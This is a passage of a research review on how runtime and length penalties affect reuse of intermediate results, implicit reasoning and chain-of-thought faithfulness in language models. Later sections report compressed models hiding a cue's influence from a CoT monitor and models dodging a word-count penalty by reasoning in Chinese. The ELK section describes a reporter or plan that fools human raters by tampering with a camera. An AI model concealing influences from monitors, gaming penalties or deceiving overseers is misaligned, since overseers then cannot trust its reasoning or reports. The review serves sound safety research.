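Another experiment fits the idea that timing matters. In networks graded on all positions, the answer at position 16 was still perfectly readable at loop 20. But when the researchers replaced that state at loop 20 with one from another run, position 17 never changed to match. It did in about 95% of cases when they inserted a state from loop 16 and also reset position 17 to its own loop-16 state. When the inserted state came from loop 20, resetting position 17 had only the effect it has without an insertion. Position 17 apparently uses the result from position 16 at a particular stage, and a later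 copy of that result does not work in its place, even though an output head can read it.

These results come from small networks trained on one artificial task, so the researchers also tested a maze-solving network released by another group in 2022. Its training was meant to prevent overthinking, and it solved all 32 test mazes at every iteration from 25 to 120. When the researchers froze each pixel as soon as its answer had settled, the network solved none of the mazes. It solved three when they waited one more iteration before freezing, 28 when they waited two, and all 32 when they waited four. The network therefore needed a similar delay despite its different architecture and task, but it was the only such network they tested.

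### Storing a result or rebuilding it

Zhang and colleagues tested whether networks repair a stored result after it is damaged. They overwrote the hidden state at a position that the frontier had already passed, then let the network continue to update it. In three of the four networks they probed, which store a result only once, the damage was permanent in at least 95% of cases. The fourth network, which tracked the 60 shuffles of five objects, restored the right answer, leaving only about 2% of the damage.

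They then replaced the states at a whole stretch of solved positions with states from another input. A network that stores results once kept 97% to 100% of the other input's answers. The self-repairing network returned to the answers for its own input at 99% of positions.

The self-repairing network had a generous budget of one loop per position, but that does not explain the repair, because the network that tracked all 120 shuffles of five objects had the same budget and could not repair anything. Self-repair seems to be rare. It is the opposite of economical reuse, since the network has to derive a result again to correct it. A runtime penalty might remove this extra work and make the network less robust, but nobody in these experiments trained a self-repairing network with such a penalty.

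### Most drift does not matter to the answer

Stopping early looks more favourable in larger models. In *SwiftLoop*, Zhao, Wan and Chen (2026) studied LOTUS, a language model that works on a maths problem in 150 hidden slots instead of writing out its reasoning. It updates all the slots in each of six loops. Attention turns each slot's hidden state into a key, which determines how much other slots draw on it, and a value, which is what they receive. If a slot stops updating, the model can cache its last keys and values so that the other slots can still read them.

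Recent stability was a poor sign that a slot had finished changing. Of the slots whose keys and values had barely changed in the previous loop, 58% later changed by more than 45% of their size. But these later changes often had little effect on the answer. The researchers froze one slot at a time, reran the remaining loops and measured the gap between the scores of the model's top two candidates for the first word of the answer. In 63% of the cases with large later changes, freezing the slot changed the gap by less than 1%.

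SwiftLoop trains a small predictor to judge from a slot's current state whether to freeze it. The training examples come from complete runs, in which the researchers can see how much the slot changed later or how much freezing it would have affected the output. The language model itself stays as it was. On grade-school maths problems, with the predictor trained on effects on the output, the results were:

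| Model | All six loops | Three loops for every slot | SwiftLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS, 1 billion weights | 59.3% | 56.6% | 58.8% at 1.8 loops |
| LOTUS, 3 billion weights | 70.7% | 39.9% | 71.1% at 5.1 loops |

The smaller model answered 1.76 times as fast, but the larger one was only 9% faster. The smaller model also froze more than half its slots before the first loop, so some of the speedup may come from slots that contributed little rather than from reusing finished results. Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to prompt reading in Ouro and Huginn. Ouro needed about two of its four loops per token, and Huginn needed 12 to 14 of its 32, mostly with little loss of accuracy.

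These results need not contradict the Mealy-machine experiments, because the interventions differed. Zhang and colleagues changed a state once and then let it update again. A store-once network can preserve an answer through those updates while other parts of the state change. Later positions may need those other parts, and freezing also stops them from changing.

The tasks also differ in how much one bad state can affect the result. In a Mealy machine, every position depends on the one before it, so one bad state can corrupt all the later ones, and Zhou and colleagues froze every state as early as possible. In LOTUS, SwiftLoop chooses which of the 150 slots to freeze, and only the final answer counts, so a slot can drift a long way without mattering if the answer hardly depends on it.

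### The same sum, learned twice

Besides reusing a stored result, a network could reuse a procedure by applying the same weights whenever a task calls for the same operation. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber tested this in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) with a simple task. The network received four numbers a, b, c and d and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs, but one set of weights for addition would have been enough for both.

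After training, the researchers froze each network and searched for the smallest set of weights that could still compute a + b. They then deleted that set and tested c + d. An LSTM still got 100% of those sums right, and a network without recurrence got 94%. Both had learned addition twice, in almost entirely separate weights. The LSTM did so even when it received the pairs one after the other and so didn't need to compute both sums at once.

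A suggested explanation is that sharing requires the network to route both pairs of numbers to the same weights and both results back out, which is hard to learn through ordinary training. In a related task, where addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, the networks shared more weights in the first and last layers, even though the operations were different. Sharing seemed to depend more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on which operation it performed.

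A runtime penalty would not obviously encourage reuse here. Two copies of an adder can compute two sums at the same time, while a single adder has to compute them one after the other, so a penalty on steps could favour duplicate weights. Pressure to use fewer weights would favour sharing, which is built into a looped transformer because it applies the same layers repeatedly.

### Do language models build on their own results?

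Depth also limits reuse in an ordinary language model. Attention at layer 30, for example, can read only what other positions computed in their first 29 layers. If an earlier token's result appears at layer 60 of 80, later tokens have only 20 layers left to use it.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that late layers contribute little to later tokens. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on maths problems, skipped one layer for all tokens up to some point, and measured how much the computation for the following tokens changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed it hardly at all, except for a few layers at the very top. The second-half layers still mattered for the token being predicted, so they seem to refine the current prediction rather than produce results that later tokens use.

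Harder problems did not shift the important computation to later layers either. Its depth stayed about the same across questions that required different numbers of linked facts and across maths problems at five levels of difficulty. The researchers used only 20 examples per level, so they could have missed small differences.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended this to Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, including some trained to reason at length. By most measures, neither long reasoning nor harder tasks increased the share of layers the models used. But the measures are unstable. For one small model, one measure put the useful depth at layer 20 on everyday text, layer 1 on school maths and layer 24 on competition maths.

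Other studies conflict with the claim that depth is fixed. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes models that collect the valid options of a multiple-choice question in early layers and choose between them later. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), removing middle and deep layers harmed reasoning and text generation most, while performance on likelihood-based tests depended mainly on shallow layers. How much the deeper layers appear to matter therefore depends on the test, which is a reason not to call late layers idle. But neither finding shows that a later layer uses a stored intermediate result.

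The most relevant reply is *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), which varies the difficulty of a reasoning task by changing the length of a chain of relations. Pretrained models used more layers to combine information across tokens when the chain was longer. Fine-tuning strengthened this effect most when it was not also required to preserve the model's general language ability. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that small models trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps, especially a model with shared layers. Depth use thus appears to depend on training, and transformers do not inevitably use a fixed depth.

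Shared layers do not guarantee reuse. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) tests Ouro on short programs that require following a chain of lines to get the answer. After three loops, Ouro-1.4B was right on 89% of two-line chains and 59% of three-line chains. On four-line chains it stayed close to chance through ten loops, even though more loops should let it follow the next link from the result it already has. Training a small set of added weights on longer chains fixed this, so the looped block could continue the computation once training required it.

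Frey and colleagues found that repeating layers helped more on maths, even without a ponder penalty. Their 12-layer model with up to three loops per layer predicted maths text better than a 36-layer model that used similar compute, but did worse on commonsense questions. This fits the idea that loops help a model process information it already has, while more layers with their own weights help it store knowledge. The researchers did not test whether one loop used an intermediate result from another, so this is not direct evidence of reuse.

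### What a penalty could gain

Reuse can save a good deal of computation if the timing is right. In the Mealy-machine task, 32 positions and 32 loops make 1,024 updates. Freezing each position when its answer appears would cut this to 528 but ruin the result. Waiting two more loops would still cut it to 589, and the networks graded on random positions kept all their final answers right at loop 32. (This counts updates only. The experiment itself ran every layer, so it saved no time.)

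A penalty on each position's updates would push towards the lower number. Whether this does harm depends on how training handles stopped positions. The networks that failed had not been trained with frozen states. If a network trains with the same halting rule it will use later, stopping too early raises the task loss, and the network might learn to make its states usable sooner. If the penalty is instead added to a finished model through a new gate, the model cannot adapt. The gate then needs to be trained on how stopping affects later computation, as SwiftLoop's predictor is, rather than on when an answer first becomes readable.

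A runtime penalty cannot encourage a network to keep results that are not needed again to reduce the task loss. It may even discourage keeping them if retention requires updates that don't improve accuracy. In an ordinary language model, pressure to finish a result in earlier layers could help with reuse, because later tokens would have more layers left to use it. But early-exit training scores the answer at an early layer, not its use by later tokens.

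Language models can also make a result from a late layer available to every layer by writing it down as a token, which the model then reads from the first layer onwards. Csordás and colleagues suggest that chain of thought makes up for the lack of step-by-step composition inside the network in this way. A penalty on written tokens therefore discourages the easiest way for such a model to store a result for reuse.

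## What happens when a language model must write less of its reasoning, or none?

A penalty on written tokens pushes a language model to work out intermediate results in its hidden states or to do without them. The effect is easiest to study in a model that is allowed to write only the answer.

### Sums without written steps

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23. Each step after the first combines the previous result with a new number, as in this problem:

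a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. What is c?

Here a is 8, b is 5 and c is 9. The training problems had one to five steps, and the model had to answer immediately. Lin and colleagues left out any test problem that shared its first two steps with a training problem, so that the model could not recall intermediate results.

When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the model solved all the new problems with up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven. Activation patching suggests that it calculated step by step. The researchers altered the numbers in the first two steps and copied the resulting hidden states into a run on the original problem. The copied states kept affecting the answer at later steps if the alteration changed the result of step two, but their effect faded from step three on if that result stayed the same. The later steps therefore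 seem to use the stored result rather than copies of the earlier numbers.

Another test limited how far back the model could attend from each token. With a window of six tokens, the length of one step, the model could no longer solve the problems, but accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached the previous step's result. The model was reusing that result, and this reuse arose without a runtime penalty, although the 12 layers set a hard cap on computation.

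The researchers then trained the same kind of model on the same problems with the steps in shuffled order. Its accuracy on five-step problems was only about 40%, and it depended heavily on how many steps subtracted a variable, as in 3 − a, instead of a number, as in a − 3:

| Steps that subtract a variable | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, in order | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
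| Five steps, shuffled | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The problem above shows why. Ignoring the variables and adding up the numbers with their signs, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, gives the correct answer, 9. But if b = a − 3 is changed to b = 3 − a, then b is −5 and c is −1, which is 22 modulo 23. The minus sign now applies to everything calculated so far, which a rule that only adds up signed numbers cannot express. Such a rule still gives 9 if it attaches the sign to the 3, and 15 if it drops the sign. The order of the steps made little difference to this model's accuracy, which also fits a rule that adds up numbers in any order.

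The rule is worse than the shortcuts defined earlier because, unlike them, it doesn't match the training data. Each step after the first has a one-in-four chance of subtracting a variable, so only about a third of five-step problems (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32) contain no such step. The model failed on most of the others, although it had been trained on the same kind of problem.

Both models had 12 layers and neither could write anything down, so the budget cannot explain why one reused its results and the other did not. When the steps are in order, the value each step needs is always in the step just before it, but when they are shuffled, the model must first find the step that defines the variable. Reuse apparently depended on how easy the earlier result was to locate. Lin and colleagues call even the method used on ordered steps a shortcut, because it relies on position without tracking variable names.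 This report counts that method as reuse, though it works only when the steps are in order.

The researchers found the same weakness in four large language models from 2024 when they told the models to answer without writing out their working. On three-step problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from nearly 100% when no step subtracted a variable to about 30% when two steps did. GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems with no such subtractions than on three-step problems with two. The researchers did not look inside these models, so the evidence that the models chain numbers is indirect. Newer models may well do better.

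### Readable long before it is usable

In arithmetic, a model can use a rule that skips the intermediate results, but questions that combine two facts are harder to answer that way. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, written as symbols, and on questions that combine two of them. Put into words, two facts might be that Ann works for Acme and that Acme is in Oslo, and the question might be "Which city is Ann's employer in?" The model has to get from Ann to Acme without writing "Acme".

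It learned this in three stages. At first it only memorised the training questions. Later it could answer new questions if both facts had appeared in other two-fact questions. Much later, it could also answer questions whose first fact had appeared only on its own.

Ye and colleagues tested whether the model had a reusable intermediate result by copying hidden states from one question's run into another's. Suppose a second question asks who founded Ben's school. The researchers replace a hidden state in that run with the corresponding one from the question about Ann. If the model then names the founder of Acme, the state represents Acme in a form that the remaining layers can use for a different purpose. These transfers worked mainly in the middle layers, and hardly ever during the memorisation stage.

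But during that stage, the output head could already read the right intermediate result from the same place in 92% of cases. The result was readable long before the model could use it, much as in the looped transformers of Zhou and colleagues. In the second stage, the same was true of facts that the model had met only on their own. Their results could be read directly in 81% of cases, and in 99% after further processing, yet the model could not answer questions that began with these facts. As the model learned to reason, states that represented the same thing in different questions came to point in similar directions, which would make it easier for later layers to treat them alike.

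One failure remained after all three stages. The model could not combine two facts if the second had never been used in that position during training, even when it had learned that fact on its own. The first result appears in the middle layers, so the second fact has to be available in later layers. Training may store it there only if questions require it, which may explain the failure.

Writing the intermediate result down removes this problem, because the model can then use all its layers to look up the second fact. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) compared models that wrote their steps with models that gave only the answer. Both had learned each individual fact, but the test questions were about people and things that had never appeared in a multi-step training question. On questions with two lookups, the models scored 100% with written steps and 0%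 without. When they had to sort three items, the scores were 92% and 18%. But both kinds of model failed when they had to find the one item that met two conditions, even though 93% of the written intermediate steps were right.

Pengmei and colleagues also found that, early in training, models often gave the right answer after skipping steps or writing steps that contradicted it. Models therefore don't always use the steps they write, which can mislead people who read the reasoning as an explanation.

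### Taking the steps away a few at a time

A model can also learn with written steps and later answer without them. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) did this by training a model to predict the hidden states of a teacher model that wrote its steps. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) introduced a simpler method. Training starts with the full written steps and removes them in stages, which in effect lowers a hard cap on written reasoning until it reaches zero.

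Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. A two-layer model trained only on questions and answers got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of the whole products, and a 12-layer model did no better. The researchers then trained the two-layer model with written steps, such as 48 + 360 = 408 for 12 × 34, and removed eight tokens of those steps after each pass through the data. After 13 passes, it got every test product right without writing any steps.

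They partly reverse-engineered this model to find out how it managed. Each digit of a product depends on several pairs of digits and a carry. For 12 × 34:

| Digit of the answer | Products needed | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With four-digit numbers, a middle digit can need four products, and its carry depends on all the products for the digits before it.

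In the first layer, each attention head at a given position attends to only two digits, one from each number, and the position's hidden state then holds information about that pair. The model spreads these pairs over many positions, including the digits of the second number, the separator marks and the answer digits it has already written. Before the model writes the next digit, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs it needs. For the hundreds digit, for example, they attend to a position where the first layer combined a hundreds digit with a units digit, and to another that holds two more of the required pairs.

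So the model appears to store partial products and read them back. A linear probe also recovered the total for each digit, including the carry, much more accurately from this model than from the one that had failed. But attention patterns only show which positions a layer reads from. Stronger evidence would come from overwriting a stored product and seeing the answer change accordingly, which Bai and colleagues did not try. A first-layer head also outputs a weighted sum of two digit vectors, so the model may be storing the pair of digits in a convenient form and computing their product later.

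The hidden method produced different intermediate results from the written one, so it is not compression as defined earlier. The written steps multiplied the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time, while the first layer worked on single pairs of digits.

The model did not strictly need the written steps. Bai and colleagues trained another two-layer model without them but added a loss for predicting the total at each answer digit, and it reached 99%. Two layers were therefore enough, but ordinary training got stuck before the model learned the middle digits. Gradually removing the written steps gave the model a way to find a solution it could already represent. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in looped transformers, which learned fast methods more reliably if they had first learned a slow one.

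*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to writing the digits in a single line. When the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 weights is enough. Step order has a similar effect on the sums, since in both cases the layout determines how far the network has to reach for an earlier result.

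*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradually removing the written steps works for a version of parity in which only some of the input bits count and the network has to discover which. Without intermediate targets, gradient training cannot learn this task from any reasonable amount of data. If eight bits count, the written steps are the parities of four pairs, the parities of two groups of four, and the answer. In the first stage, the training data includes all of these, and the first layer learns to combine pairs of bits. The second stage blanks out the four pair parities, which the first layer can now compute, and the second layer learns to combine them. After a third stage, the network needs only the input bits.

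Each layer thus takes over one level of the written reasoning and builds on what the layer below has computed. Removing the reasoning one level at a time takes three stages here, compared with seven for removing it one step at a time. The proof is for a simplified transformer with several parts fixed in advance. The blanks stay in the sequence as working space, so the network doesn't write the steps one after another but still computes at all those positions.

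### Three ways to reward brevity

A milder approach keeps the written reasoning but rewards the model for making it shorter. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Methods differ in how length affects the score.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, cut each response off after L tokens before scoring it:

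reward = 1 if the first L tokens contain the correct answer, otherwise 0

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in the prompt and penalized the model for missing it in either direction:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − α × |target − length|

They set α to 0.0003 and drew targets at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens. They then trained a second version, L1-Max, in which the target is an upper limit:

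reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × [α × (target − length) + 0.5, kept between 0 and 1]

The third method compares each response with the others that the model wrote for the same problem. It comes from the developers of the Kimi k1.5 model, and Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give the formula as

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + β × λ, where λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

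For a wrong response, a positive λ counts as zero, so the model never gains by being wrong quickly.

Suppose a model writes four responses to one problem. The limit and the target are both 1,000 tokens, α is 0.0003 and β is 0.2:

| Response | ThinkPrune | L1 | L1-Max | Group-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong, 200 tokens | 0 | −0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| B: correct, 400 tokens | 1 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 1.06 |
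| C: correct, 800 tokens | 1 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| D: correct, 1,200 tokens | 0 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

For example, the basic L1 reward for response B is 1 − 0.0003 × 600 = 0.82. In the group-relative column, its λ is 0.5 − 200/1,000 = 0.3, so its reward is 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.06.

ThinkPrune sets a hard cap, so B and C get the same reward. But response length varies between attempts, so a model that usually writes 900 tokens will sometimes exceed the cap. Writing less lowers that risk, so the cap also rewards brevity to some extent. The basic L1 reward penalizes departures from a chosen length, much as PonderNet penalizes departures from a prior, so it is higher for C than for B, which is too far below the target. The group-relative reward favors shorter responses at every length, since some responses are always shorter than others.

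A strict length target can also give a quick wrong guess a higher reward than a long correct solution. With a target of 100 tokens, a correct L1 response of 4,000 tokens receives a reward of 1 − 0.0003 × 3,900 = −0.17, while a wrong response of exactly 100 tokens receives 0. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) says that its developers trained the model for about 300 steps with the basic L1 reward and then about 100 with L1-Max.

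### What the models stop writing

Hou and colleagues tightened the limit from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000, and tested three models on four sets of maths problems without a tight limit:

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 | 3,574 | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 | 3,370 | 65.7% | 63.2% |
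| QwQ-32B | 8,763 | 4,494 | 85.6% | 82.4% |

The first model had no earlier reinforcement learning, so the extra training may have hidden some of the harm from the tighter limit. The other two had already been through reinforcement learning, and their accuracy dropped by two to three percentage points. All three models still wrote more on hard problems. On one set of competition problems, the first model wrote 5,631 tokens on average, well above any limit it had trained under. QwQ-32B could shorten its reasoning considerably with little loss of accuracy, but past a certain point its accuracy fell sharply.

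Hou and colleagues counted certain words in the first model's responses to see what had gone. Per thousand tokens, words that signal hesitation or self-correction became much rarer, those that signal checking became slightly rarer, and those that signal calculation became a little more common. They also used GPT-4o to sort the reasoning into phases and found a similar pattern, with less reassessment and fewer alternative approaches. The text stayed readable, since it was about as predictable to another language model as before (a perplexity of 1.90, compared with 1.91).

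L1 shows the same tendency. When Aggarwal and Welleck asked it for 512 tokens instead of 4,096, it used words for self-correction and checking about half as often. The short reasoning was still useful. L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four maths tests with about 720 tokens per problem, while the ordinary model it is derived from averaged 41.0% with slightly more.

Most of what disappears looks like repetition and double-checking, which a model can leave out without doing the work anywhere else. But some of the missing text may have been necessary. The model could now be doing those steps in its hidden states, as the multiplication model does, or relying on a cruder rule that usually gives the same answer. We can't distinguish these possibilities from word counts and accuracy. None of the studies of length rewards described here, including the one by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, probed or patched hidden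 states before and after training, so we can't tell from them whether shorter reasoning goes with more reuse inside the model. One could check by probing for, and then patching, an intermediate value that the model no longer writes.

### Does shorter reasoning still predict the answers?

Written reasoning is faithful if it accurately describes how the model arrived at its answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured whether the reasoning helps to predict what the model will do in similar cases. They showed three other language models a question and the first model's answer, and had them predict its answer to a related question, with and without its reasoning. The faithfulness score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provides:

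faithfulness = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen3-8B before any length training, the predictions were right 68.3% of the time without the reasoning and 77.8% with it. The reasoning therefore added 9.5 of the 31.7 percentage points needed to reach 100%, a score of about 30%.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B on competition maths with each of the three methods: ThinkPrune, the basic L1 reward and the group-relative reward. The related questions came from seven other tasks, such as predicting from a description whether a person has heart disease or will leave their job. They tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which makes five settings per model and 15 in all. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of them, but not always where the reasoning had shrunk most:

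| Model and method | Change in length | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, group-relative | −65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune | −42% | 29.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, group-relative | −75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Olmo3-7B, ThinkPrune | −29% | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| Olmo3-7B, L1 with target 1,000 | about −70% | 38.4% | 21.3% |

In the first row, faithfulness rose even though the reasoning was 65% shorter. With L1, Qwen3-8B scored 30.6% at the shortest target length and 25.3% at the longest.

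The better explanation is that the models had become less consistent. The researchers measured consistency by asking each question ten times and recording how often the model gave its most common answer. Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and only 0.46 with the change in length. Inconsistency limits the faithfulness score whatever the reasoning contains. If a model gives its most common answer only 60% of the time, nobody can predict its answer more than 60% of the time. In most of the settings where faithfulness fell, this lower limit accounted for more than half of the loss, but only about a quarter for Qwen3-4B at the two shorter L1 targets.

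The diabetes task, in which the model predicts from a patient's description whether she has diabetes, shows how this happens. Before length training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. Its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor, so anyone who read it could predict the model's other answers well. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, the model answered yes in 91% of its responses for patients with diabetic glucose, about half for those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter for those with normal glucose. The reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, but the answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and faithfulness from 76.7% to 11.8%.

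This score therefore reflects more than the honesty of the text, because a response might correctly describe how the model reached that answer and still be a poor guide to its next one. Training could also make models more consistent. For Qwen3-4B with L1, consistency on a bank-marketing task rose from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%, and faithfulness rose by about 20 percentage points.

The reasoning itself did get somewhat worse in cases where a small difference between two patients changed the model's answer, though it was already misleading in such cases before length training. In one pair, two women differed only in their genetic risk, and the original Olmo3-7B answered no for the woman with low risk and yes for the one with medium risk. Its reasoning about the first woman had set genetic risk aside and focused on glucose. All three predictors that read this reasoning wrongly predicted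 another no, while all three that did not read it predicted yes. Across all tasks, the original models' reasoning lowered prediction accuracy in such cases by two to three percentage points, and length training lowered it by a further three to eight in ten of the 15 settings.

The 15 settings come from only nine trained models, so they are not 15 independent tests. Olmo3-7B also barely responded to its L1 targets. On a set of 500 maths problems, it wrote between 1,231 and 1,422 tokens on average whether the target was 512 or 3,000, so its three L1 results are nearly the same result. Its accuracy on those problems fell from 92% to about 70%, so this training had damaged the model more generally. Because Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared the trained models only with the originals, some of the inconsistency might come from further training on maths and not from the pressure to be brief.

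### Does it still reveal what influenced the model?

People may only want to catch a particular kind of behaviour, rather than predict a model's answers in general. Monitorability is how well someone who reads only the model's reasoning can detect that behaviour. To measure this, Lewis-Lim and colleagues inserted a cue into a question, such as a user's political views or a remark that most doctors choose a certain diagnosis, and checked whether the cue changed the model's answer. Another language model, the monitor, then read the reasoning and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a high score requires both catching real influence and avoiding false alarms, so a monitor that always or never reports an influence scores 0.

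Monitorability fell less than faithfulness. When the cue was a user's views, monitorability was at most 0.08 below the original model's in every setting, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. Mentioning such an influence takes only a sentence, and the shortest responses still tended to begin by summarizing the user's views and to relate the answer to them.

The medical cues were harder to detect after heavy compression. The detection score fell by 0.1 or less in most settings, but with an L1 target of 512 tokens it fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. The loss depended more on how much a model's reasoning had shrunk relative to its original length (a correlation of 0.68) than on its absolute length. At the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

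Training made the cue's influence harder to see in two ways. Sometimes the reasoning left the cue out. In one medical question, the correct treatment was dantrolene, but the cue recommended cyproheptadine. The original Qwen3-8B chose cyproheptadine and gave the cue as its reason. The compressed version also chose it but gave only clinical arguments. At the shortest target, the monitor classified Qwen3-8B's reasoning as ignoring the cue in 40% of the responses that followed it, compared with 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue, but as agreeing with a conclusion reached on other grounds. The share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%. Some models also followed the medical cues more often after training.

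Earlier studies disagree about length penalties. Guan and colleagues (2025), who developed this way of scoring monitorability, worried, among others, that compression could remove important reasoning. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and, according to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, confirmed this on toy tasks by penalizing reasoning above a fixed length. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from penalizing the number of words. These results may be compatible, since Lewis-Lim and colleagues found clear losses only under heavy compression, but the tasks and penalties differ too much to be sure.

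In the experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, the models also got around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that counts words by looking for spaces would count a long passage as only a few words. If the penalty counted words this way, the models evaded it, as Graves's networks did when they lowered their expected number of steps without stopping any sooner. Counting tokens instead of words would close this loophole, since Chinese text uses tokens too.

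## Would a time penalty favour reporting what a model knows over simulating a human's answer?

A model's written reasoning can omit facts that influenced its answer, so researchers would also like to read those facts from its internal state. Christiano and colleagues call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), where latent knowledge means facts that a model uses in its predictions but does not output. A runtime penalty might favour the direct translator over the human simulator, the two kinds of reporter described earlier, because the translator only has to read what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to compute what a person would conclude.

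The whole argument concerns imagined networks. Christiano and colleagues propose a training method, try to think of a situation, however unlikely, in which it would produce a dishonest reporter, and reject the method if they find one. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method can fail, but not how often it would.

### A diamond and a camera

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the camera would show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the system searches for actions whose forecasts they would rate highly. Many of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake can get the same rating as a plan that protects it, because the videos look alike. But the predictor could hardly forecast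 the video correctly without working out that the swap will happen.

People therefore want to ask the reporter whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on scenes that they can judge reliably:

| Scene | In the training data? | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | Gone | Gone | Gone |
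| A thief tampers with the camera clumsily | Yes | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief tampers with the camera undetectably | No | Gone | Gone | In the room |

Both reporters therefore have the same training loss, and adding more scenes of these kinds will not change that. If people misjudge a training scene, the simulator reproduces their mistake and gets a lower loss than the translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, partly because a method that favoured the translator under this assumption would probably also tolerate a few errors.

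Trickier scenes help only up to a point. Suppose one person operates the vault, deliberately fools the others and then labels the scene. The camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets this scene wrong. But a reporter that checks all 100 gets it right using only ideas that a person could have had.

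The simulator to worry about is therefore a thorough one, which does the best inference it can with human concepts. It still fails when the tampering relies on something people don't understand, such as an unknown effect in transistors. But such thorough inference takes time, which is much of the case for a time penalty.

### What each reporter has to work out

Christiano and colleagues compare the two by assuming that the predictor and people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of quantities, called nodes, and the probabilities that link them. One node might be the voltage in a wire, and another whether the diamond is in the room. Inference means using the known nodes to work out how likely each possible value of the others is. Real neural networks are much messier, but it would be odd for a method to work on them and fail in this simple case.

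Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space, which records what is there. A person's net has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The translator searches the predictor's nodes for the diamond and converts its position into one of these values. The simulator uses only the predictor's nodes for the video and the actions, then does inference in the person's net, as a person watching the video would.

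One way to favour the translator is to penalise complexity, meaning the amount of information needed to specify the reporter. In practice this might be a penalty on large weights. The translator sounds simpler than the simulator, because it only has to contain a rule for finding each human concept among the predictor's nodes, while the simulator has to contain the whole human net and a procedure for inference in it.

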